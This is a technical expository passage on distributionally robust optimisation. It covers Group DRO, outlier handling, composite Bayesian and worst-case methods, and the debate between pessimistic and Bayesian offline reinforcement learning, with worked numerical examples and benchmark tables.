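Using estimated groups can be worse than using none. In Massachusetts, the pretrained model of Kim and colleagues was right 77.0% of the time on its worst group. Training it with estimated groups lowered this to 70.9%, while training with the true groups raised it to 79.3%. Splitting each class into eight clusters instead of two also reduced the method's worst-group accuracy on the five tasks in the table, from 72.6% to 61.4%.

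Even correct groups offer no protection if their members change. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this with the hair-colour task. They trained networks on blond men without glasses, then tested them on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data. No mixture of the training groups contains a blond man with glasses, so the ambiguity set didn't cover this change.

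Jo and colleagues added a Wasserstein ball around each group, with a larger radius for smaller groups. If one group has a hundredth as many examples as another, its radius is ten times as large. This raised the worst-group accuracy on men with glasses to 72.1%. On the original data, the method scored 90.4%, slightly more than Group DRO. Its average accuracy on the changed data was 91.3%, compared with 92.4% for Group DRO. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) similarly found in simulations that, when the inputs shifted, Group DRO had a higher worst-case loss than a method designed for that shift. The two matched when the inputs stayed the same.

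An earlier comparison by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, published in 2021, tested a harder kind of change, in which the test data came from an entirely new source. For example, a network might train on photographs and paintings and then have to classify sketches. Averaged across seven datasets, no method they tested, including Group DRO, beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point. This is consistent with the large gains elsewhere, because Group DRO is designed for new mixtures of the training groups, and a sketch isn't a mixture of photographs and paintings.

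As of late 2026, the case for Group DRO is therefore strong when researchers know the relevant groups, future data contain the same groups in different proportions, and training keeps the model from memorising its examples. There is much less evidence that optimising for the worst distribution in a generic ball around the data offers protection.

### Outliers in the training data

A method that concentrates on the highest losses will also concentrate on errors in the data. Suppose that 1% of the training examples have wrong labels. Classifier A has a loss of 0.1 on each correctly labelled example and 10 on each mislabelled one. Classifier B makes less confident predictions, and its losses are 0.5 and 3. The average loss is 0.20 for A and 0.53 for B, so ordinary training selects A. The average over the worst 10% of examples is 1.09 for A and 0.75 for B, so minimizing this tail average selects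 B, although A is better on every correctly labelled example.

Runtian Zhai and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2021 called DORO, which discards the small share of examples with the highest losses before applying DRO to the rest. If it discards 1% here, the tail average becomes 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A does better. But high loss alone doesn't show whether an example is an error or a rare but correct case, so DORO may also discard people in a minority whom DRO should protect.

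### Combining a posterior with a worst case

Some recent methods use Bayesian weights and a worst case together. Dellaporta and colleagues compare two ways to do this. If P_h is the distribution under hypothesis h and w_h is its posterior weight, the methods score a decision by

average of worst cases = Σ_h w_h · max_{Q near P_h} E_Q[loss]

worst case around the average = max_{Q near Σ_h w_h P_h} E_Q[loss]

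The first, due to Shapiro and colleagues, has the same structure as the infra-Bayesian score. The second is a single ball around a Bayesian mixture of the hypotheses. Dellaporta and colleagues had proposed this kind of set in earlier work.

Chen and Xu (2026), in *A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming*, use the first structure when part of the model is reliable. For example, they assume that investment returns follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution and others with more frequent extremes. They use a posterior for the centre and shape, and an ambiguity set for how far returns can stray from the centre. They argue that a generic ambiguity set would make decisions needlessly cautious because it would include distributions that violate the known structure. In their experiments, the method did substantially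 better than using the average over past data and than standard DRO.

Both methods that Dellaporta and colleagues compare have trouble when every hypothesis is wrong, because the posterior can concentrate on a poor model. Their robust version instead starts from uncertainty about the distribution that produced the data. It randomly reweights the data many times and fits the closest model to each reweighted version. It also measures distance by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of smooth functions under two distributions. In the earlier example with 20% outliers, the true distribution is 0.55 from the new centre and the unrealistic one is 0.65, so a ball around that centre can now contain the true distribution without the unrealistic one.

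They tested the method on newsvendor problems with the same costs of 3 and 8, using 20 observations and repeating each experiment 100 times. When real demand had two peaks but the model allowed only one, the standard Bayesian sets needed a very large radius and led to high costs. The robust version and a ball placed directly around the data, without a model, both did much better. For one product, the ball without a model usually had a slightly lower average cost at small radii, while the robust version had less variable costs. For five products, the ball without a model was slightly better on both measures.

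When outliers made up 10% or 20% of the training data and the test data had none, the robust version balanced average cost and variability in cost better than the other methods. With clean data, the standard Bayesian sets beat it. In a problem with five investments and 100 observations, outliers worsened the results of every method except the robust version. The robust version also takes more computing time, so it seems worth using mainly when there is reason to distrust the model or the data.

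### When the worst case is infinite

Chen and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the training data are clean but future data are contaminated. When demand has no upper limit, they keep the worst-case cost finite by confining the contamination to a bounded region that holds most of the data.

They set aside m observations to find how large the region must be. The best they can guarantee with 95% confidence is that at most √(ln 40 / 2m) of outcomes fall outside it, which is about 4.3% for 1,000 observations. They also derive a bound on the true expected loss, but part of it concerns outcomes outside the region, and nobody can calculate that part from the training data alone.

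They tested the method on newsvendor problems with five products, with 0%, 10% or 20% of test cases coming from sudden surges in demand. With surges, it had the best combination of low average cost and low variability in cost of the methods compared. Without surges, a large ε made it too cautious, but at its best setting it came close to the best of the other methods. It took 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 23.5 seconds for a Wasserstein method designed to resist outliers.

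In a second test, Chen and colleagues predicted house prices in western California from data on the eastern half of the state. The average error was about $107,000 for their method, $123,000 for a Wasserstein method, $127,000 for ordinary training and $130,000 for the tail average. The worst 2% of errors averaged $239,000 for their method and $277,000 for ordinary training. Some of this advantage may come from the statistical model at the centre of their set, since the other methods worked directly from the data. They also added the same kind of bounded contamination to Group DRO and tested it on the online comments, where worst-group accuracy rose from 46% to 52% and mean accuracy from 77% to 83%.

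The two kinds of contamination require opposite responses. Suppose the shop's records include a single day with demand of 110. The shop should ignore that day if the figure was a typing error, and Dellaporta and colleagues' method largely would. But if it was the first sign of future surges, the shop should prepare for more of them, which is the purpose of Chen and colleagues' set. The shop needs to find out which it was before choosing a method.

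## What has offline reinforcement learning shown?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must produce a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment records or a robot's logs, without trying anything out. The record doesn't show what would have happened after actions that nobody took, so many models of the world fit it equally well. Most researchers have dealt with this by making their agents pessimistic. Since 2022, some have argued for a Bayesian average instead, and in 2026 the two approaches were compared on a large set of shared tests.

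The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent sees a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t and γ is slightly below 1.

### Why a maximiser overvalues what the data don't cover

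Suppose one action is worth 1 and nine others are worth 0. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of the good action and one trial of each of the others, and every trial has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest recorded average picks a bad one about 79% of the time, because at least one of the nine noisy trials usually comes out above 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

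The problem gets worse over many steps. A common method estimates Q(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, by repeating the update

Q(s, a) ← reward + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. If the agent overvalues some action in s′, the maximum selects that action and the update copies the error back to s. An agent that could act would try the overvalued action, get less than it expected and lower its estimate. An offline agent never gets this correction. Planning inside a learned model has the same weakness, since the search for a good policy tends to find the places where the model wrongly predicts high rewards.

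### Making the estimates pessimistic

A robust MDP applies the worst-case rule directly:

max_π min_{m in M} J(π, m)

Here J(π, m) is the expected total reward of policy π in model m, and M is the set of models that fit the data. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, analyse a method of this kind. One way to define M is to include every model whose average distance from the best-fitting model is at most ε, where the average runs over the recorded states and actions. The models in M can then differ greatly about anything the record leaves out. (If M is rectangular, the worst model can also change from step to step.)

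Finding the minimum over such a set is hard when the models are neural networks, so many methods subtract a penalty instead. Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang analysed this idea in 2021 under the name of pessimistic value iteration, which uses

pessimistic Q(s, a) = estimated Q(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

where Γ(s, a) is large enough to exceed the estimation error with high probability. In the example with ten actions, suppose Γ is 2/√n for an action with n trials. The good action loses only 0.02, while each of the others loses 2. A bad action now wins only if its noise is above 2.98, and the agent's error rate falls from 79% to about 1.3%.

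MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, trains several models and replaces each reward in an imagined trajectory with

reward − λ · U(s, a)

where U measures how uncertain the models' predictions are and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by Aviral Kumar and colleagues, also from 2020, needs no model. It adds a term to the training loss for each recorded state:

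α · [ln Σ_a e^(Q(s, a)) − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions]

Suppose a state has two actions, with Q-values of 5 and 8, and the record contains only the first. The bracket equals 8.05 − 5 = 3.05. Lowering the second value to 3 reduces the bracket to 0.13, so training pushes down the values of unrecorded actions unless doing so would sharply increase the rest of the loss.

### How close a penalty comes to a true minimum

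Some of these methods take the maximum in the Q update only over recorded actions. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) prove that this is an exact worst case in a robust MDP, but over an extreme set of models, in which an unrecorded action may bring the lowest possible reward forever. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every unrecorded action is then worth −100. CQL lowers values by an amount that depends on α, so it needn't lower them that far.

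The penalty in MOPO is a looser approximation. Ni and colleagues start from an opponent who can change the model at a price, as in Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences. If V is the value of the next state, the opponent's best move reduces its expected value to

−θ ln E[e^(−V/θ)] ≈ average of V − (variance of V)/(2θ)

The right-hand side drops the later terms of the expansion. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability and θ = 10. The exact score is 3.80 and the approximation is 3.75. If the values are instead 0 and 100, the exact score is 6.9 but the approximation is 50 − 125 = −75, far below the worst possible value. In practice, researchers also replace the variance with disagreement among their learned models. Experiments with penalties therefore test a related kind of pessimism, and a bad result for a large penalty isn't necessarily evidence against the worst-case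 rule.

### What the coverage theorems promise

The benefit of pessimism is easiest to prove for a single step. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than Γ, and the agent picks the action â with the highest pessimistic value. For any other action a,

true value of â ≥ estimate of â − Γ(â) ≥ estimate of a − Γ(a) ≥ true value of a − 2Γ(a)

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle one holds because the agent chose â over a. Only the uncertainty about a appears in the final expression. The agent therefore does nearly as well as any action it has plenty of data on, however little it knows about the others. A plain maximiser has no such guarantee, because its loss also depends on the error for the action it picks, as in the example with nine bad actions.

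For policies that act over many steps, the theorems depend on coverage, which compares how often a policy would visit each state and action with how often they appear in the data. If a policy would spend 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 2% of the data, the ratio is 10. The highest such ratio is a common measure of how badly the data cover that policy. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, note that early theorems required the data to cover every state and action, while later ones require coverage only of the policy the agent has to match. Uehara and Sun's theorem, one of the later kind, shows that if the true model is in the class the agent considers, their pessimistic method can compete with any policy the data cover, and the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the complexity of the class.

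In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) surveys many such results and finds that the amount of data needed is usually a coverage factor times a complexity factor, divided by the square of the permitted error. Halving the error takes about four times as much data. If the target policy visits something that the record doesn't contain, the coverage factor is infinite and the guarantee fails without further assumptions.

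Pessimism's guarantee is relative to the data, so if every policy the data cover is poor, the agent may do no better than a poor policy. Pessimism also isn't the only way to get such a result. Uehara and Sun also analyse a Bayesian method that repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and uses it to improve the policy a little. This method is near-optimal too when the data cover only part of the problem, but its guarantee is an average over the prior and doesn't hold for every possible world.

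### Is pessimism the best rule in theory?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested the case for pessimism on bandits, where the agent uses the record to pick one arm. They considered every rule that scores arm i by

average recorded reward + α/√n_i

where n_i is the number of recorded pulls. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic and a positive α makes it optimistic, while α = 0 gives the plain maximiser. They judged each rule by its regret in the worst possible problem, and proved that all of them are as good as any rule can be, up to a logarithmic factor, provided α isn't too large in either direction.

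This result differs from the example with ten actions because that example happened to suit the pessimist. An opponent who designs the problem can make the arm with the fewest records the best one, so that the pessimist misses it, or a bad one, so that the optimist may choose it. The worst-case regret of every rule therefore depends on that arm.

The rules do differ on particular problems. Pessimism works well when at least one good arm has many records. Optimism works well when there is a good arm and every arm worse than it has many records, since the agent then knows which arms to avoid. The second condition is usually harder to meet. If chance decides which five of ten arms have plenty of data, Xiao and colleagues' regret bound is lower for pessimism than for optimism at least 99.6% of the time. With two arms, the corresponding figure is 50%. These figures compare upper bounds on regret,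 but in simulations with 100 arms, pessimism was also best on some problems and optimism was best on others.

Xiao and colleagues then proposed a criterion that does favour pessimism. It compares a rule's regret with how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value from the data. It therefore penalises a large regret less when the best arm has few records, which is where pessimism does badly. That is reasonable for someone who wants to make the most of what the data show, but less so for someone who suspects that the people who produced the data were doing the wrong thing.

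### An agent that can test its guesses

In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), Dibya Ghosh and colleagues argued for a Bayesian alternative. Their agent maximises its average value over the models, and its policy may depend on everything it has seen since it started acting. After training, the agent doesn't know which world it faces, but it can learn more about that world as it acts. Their practical algorithm still took the minimum over several value estimates, so it didn't test the Bayesian idea on its own.

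Ni and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bandit that lasts 100 rounds. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The record contains only pulls of arm 0, so arm 1's chance of giving a reward could be anything. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always pulls arm 0 and collects a total reward of about 50. The worst-case rule also favors arm 0, because under the hypothesis that arm 1 never gives a reward, each pull of it loses 0.5 on average.

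The Bayesian agent tries arm 1 and then commits to whichever arm looks better. If the test takes ten pulls, the agent earns about 90 when arm 1 pays 90% of the time and about 46 when it pays 10% of the time, so it risks about 4 for a chance to gain about 40. The agents that Ni and colleagues trained behaved this way. The Bayesian did slightly worse than the pessimist when arm 1 was the worse arm, and much better when arm 1 was the better one.

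Ni and colleagues also compare how much coverage each approach needs. For each model, they divide its error on the states and actions that a policy would visit by its error on the recorded ones. The pessimist's requirement is the highest such ratio over all models in the set. Suppose model A has errors of 0.02 and 0.01, for a ratio of 2, while model B fits the record perfectly but has an error of 0.5 on the states and actions the policy would visit, for an infinite ratio. The pessimist's requirement is then infinite. The Bayesian version averages the errors before dividing, so a single bad model does not determine the result. With weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, it is (0.018 + 0.05)/0.009, or about 7.6. Using these ratios, they prove that the Bayesian policy beats the pessimistic one by a definite margin on some problems. The proof constructs a bandit in which the rarely recorded arm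 is the better one, and it does not show how common such problems are.

### NEUBAY on 33 datasets

To extend the idea beyond bandits, Ni and colleagues built an algorithm called NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"). It trains 128 neural-network models on the recorded data, keeps the best 100 and gives them equal weights. It then trains a policy with memory on simulated trajectories, each generated by one model from start to finish, without penalizing uncertainty.

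NEUBAY has no penalty to control overvaluation, so it uses long imagined trajectories instead. A trajectory of H steps ends with an estimate of all later rewards, discounted by a factor of γ^H. If that estimate is too high by 100 and γ = 0.99, the error adds 95 to the total after 5 steps but only about 8 after 256. Most earlier methods stopped after 1 to 20 steps because a model's errors build up. NEUBAY stops a trajectory when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data, which typically allows 64 to 512 steps. With a stricter limit, which kept most trajectories to ten steps or fewer, the average score on one group of tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. NEUBAY therefore accounts for uncertainty by not relying on its models far from the data, without assuming that those regions are bad.

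The tests used 33 datasets from simulated robots. D4RL and NeoRL are collections of such datasets, and their locomotion tasks involve running, hopping or walking. In the Adroit tasks a robotic hand manipulates objects, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot navigates a maze. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a learned model |
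|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY is behind in every row, though only slightly in the first. A pessimistic method without a model did better still on Adroit, with an average of 35.2. NEUBAY set the best average score to date on 7 of the 33 individual datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It raised the best score from 95.5 to 106.4 for a walking robot with data from a moderately good policy, but another of the seven gains was only from 81.0 to 81.1.

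These results show that an agent can be competitive on many tasks without pessimism, which few people would have expected from the earlier literature. They don't show that averaging is better overall. The comparison is also a little imprecise, because most of the other methods' scores come from their original publications, which used different amounts of training.

### What a penalty adds

A cleaner test restores an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and changes nothing else. The penalty's strength, λ, is scaled to be roughly comparable across datasets. The last two rows leave out datasets on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

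| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Large penalties lower the score in every row. The small gain at λ = 0.2 in the first row comes from one dataset, hopper-medium, which records a moderately good policy controlling a one-legged robot. The penalty raises the score on that dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but lowers the average over the other eleven from 82.5 to 78.1.

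Pessimism also helps on datasets other than Hopper-medium. When the hopping robot's data came from random behaviour, a penalty of 0.04 raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2, and on a task with human demonstrations of handling a pen, a penalty of 1 raised it from 20.8 to 35.9. The best strength was different each time. Picking the best of the five penalties for each D4RL dataset after seeing the scores would give an average of 86.8, higher than any method in the earlier comparison. That average overstates the penalty's benefit because the choice uses the test results, but it suggests that the right amount of pessimism varies a great deal and that no fixed amount does nearly as well.

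The test also slightly favours λ = 0, because Ni and colleagues had tuned NEUBAY's other settings without a penalty. More importantly, they chose two of those settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the real environment. This is common practice, and the developers of the competing methods did it too. But someone who has only a fixed record can't do this, and could easily choose a penalty that is much too strong or too weak. Ni and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by testing policies inside the learned models instead.

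### Does data quality explain the pattern?

Ni and colleagues sort the datasets by how well the recorded policy performed and by how much of the problem it covered.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The bandit suggests a reason for this. A pessimist stays close to the recorded behaviour, which works badly when most of that behaviour is poor. On D4RL data from random policies, a penalty of 5 reduced the running robot's score from 37.0 to 1.2 and the walking robot's from 34.1 to 0. Staying close does little harm when the record includes good behaviour, and the strongest penalty made only a modest difference on data that mixed medium and expert policies.

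Coverage matters because 100 networks trained on data from a few narrow paths may all make the same mistakes elsewhere, and averaging doesn't remove shared mistakes. Ni and colleagues think limits of this kind may explain the weak results on narrow data.

The evidence for coverage is stronger than the evidence for quality. Five of the fifteen datasets in the last row are mazes whose recorded policies scored below 30 out of 100, and Ni and colleagues acknowledge that one could call them low quality. NEUBAY was far behind the best method on all five. If they were moved to the first row, NEUBAY would be among the best on 5 of 16 low-quality datasets and 3 of the remaining 10 narrow ones, nearly the same rate, compared with 5 of the 7 with moderate coverage.

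The ability to test guesses explains less of NEUBAY's success than one would expect from the bandit. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, so that it could no longer learn from experience in the new world, the average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. On the four mazes, it fell from 43.2 to 1.3. In most of the locomotion tasks, then, the agent did well by averaging over models during training, with little need to identify the correct one.

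### Methods in between

Two later methods from 2026 weight the models unequally. The first, PSPO, comes from Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*. It trains ten models, draws one at random to generate each imagined step, and has no uncertainty penalty. Model m has a probability proportional to

e^(−β · F(m))

where F(m) is the average squared gap between the agent's current Q-values and the values that model m would imply. With β = 1, a model whose average squared gap is 1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as one whose average squared gap is 3.

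PSPO averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for the best other method tested, and scored highest on 13 of them. It is still cautious, because it penalises the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour, although its authors describe it as free of pessimism. Removing that penalty lowered the score by 79% for a walking robot with expert data, but by only 6% for a running robot with medium data. PSPO's weights also differ from an ordinary posterior because they give more weight to models that agree with the agent's own value estimates, which may be wrong. On the running robot's data, they usually left the equivalent of no more than two models in use.

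Lin, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare PSPO with NEUBAY, but both methods were tested on 12 of the same datasets. On these, PSPO averages 84.0, NEUBAY 80.1, and the best pessimistic method in NEUBAY's comparison 83.6. PSPO's lead over NEUBAY again comes entirely from hopper-medium. Without that dataset, NEUBAY averages 82.5 and PSPO 81.7.

The second method, PhyB, from Lin, Wang and Zheng's *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), weights its average towards the worst case. It draws N models, keeps the k that predict the lowest value for the action in question, and weights each in proportion to e^(−q/λ), where q is its predicted value. Suppose four models predict 10, 8, 6 and 2. With k = 2 and λ = 4, the method keeps the last two, with weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and the score is about 3.1. The plain average is 6.5 and the minimum is 2. The opponent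 chooses the same weights under multiplier preferences, but here they apply only to the most pessimistic models. Keeping more models makes the score less pessimistic, and keeping one gives the minimum of the sample. Lin, Wang and Zheng report state-of-the-art results on D4RL with the same settings for every dataset, which avoids some of the tuning problem.

### When learning continues after deployment

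Pessimism makes the most sense when the agent can't change its first choice. Zhang and Sinclair study agents that start with a record of past experience and then keep learning in a world that may differ from the one the record came from. Their algorithm keeps two estimates, one from new experience alone and one that also uses the record, and uses whichever is more reliable. They prove that the upper bound on its regret is no higher than for learning without the record, and is lower when the record is informative enough. Their analysis and simulations suggest that, in this setting, extracting as much information as possible from the record works better than making the offline estimates pessimistic. The result covers a restricted class of MDPs and assumes that the agent knows a limit on how much the two worlds differ.

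Whether it is wise to learn while acting also depends on how bad a mistake can be. In the bandit of Ni and colleagues, each test of the unknown arm loses at most half a point on average. In the experiment by Aryal and colleagues, ten test pulls of the trapped arm would have had a nearly 10% chance of losing 1,000 at least once. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues themselves suggest putting the uncertainty penalty back.
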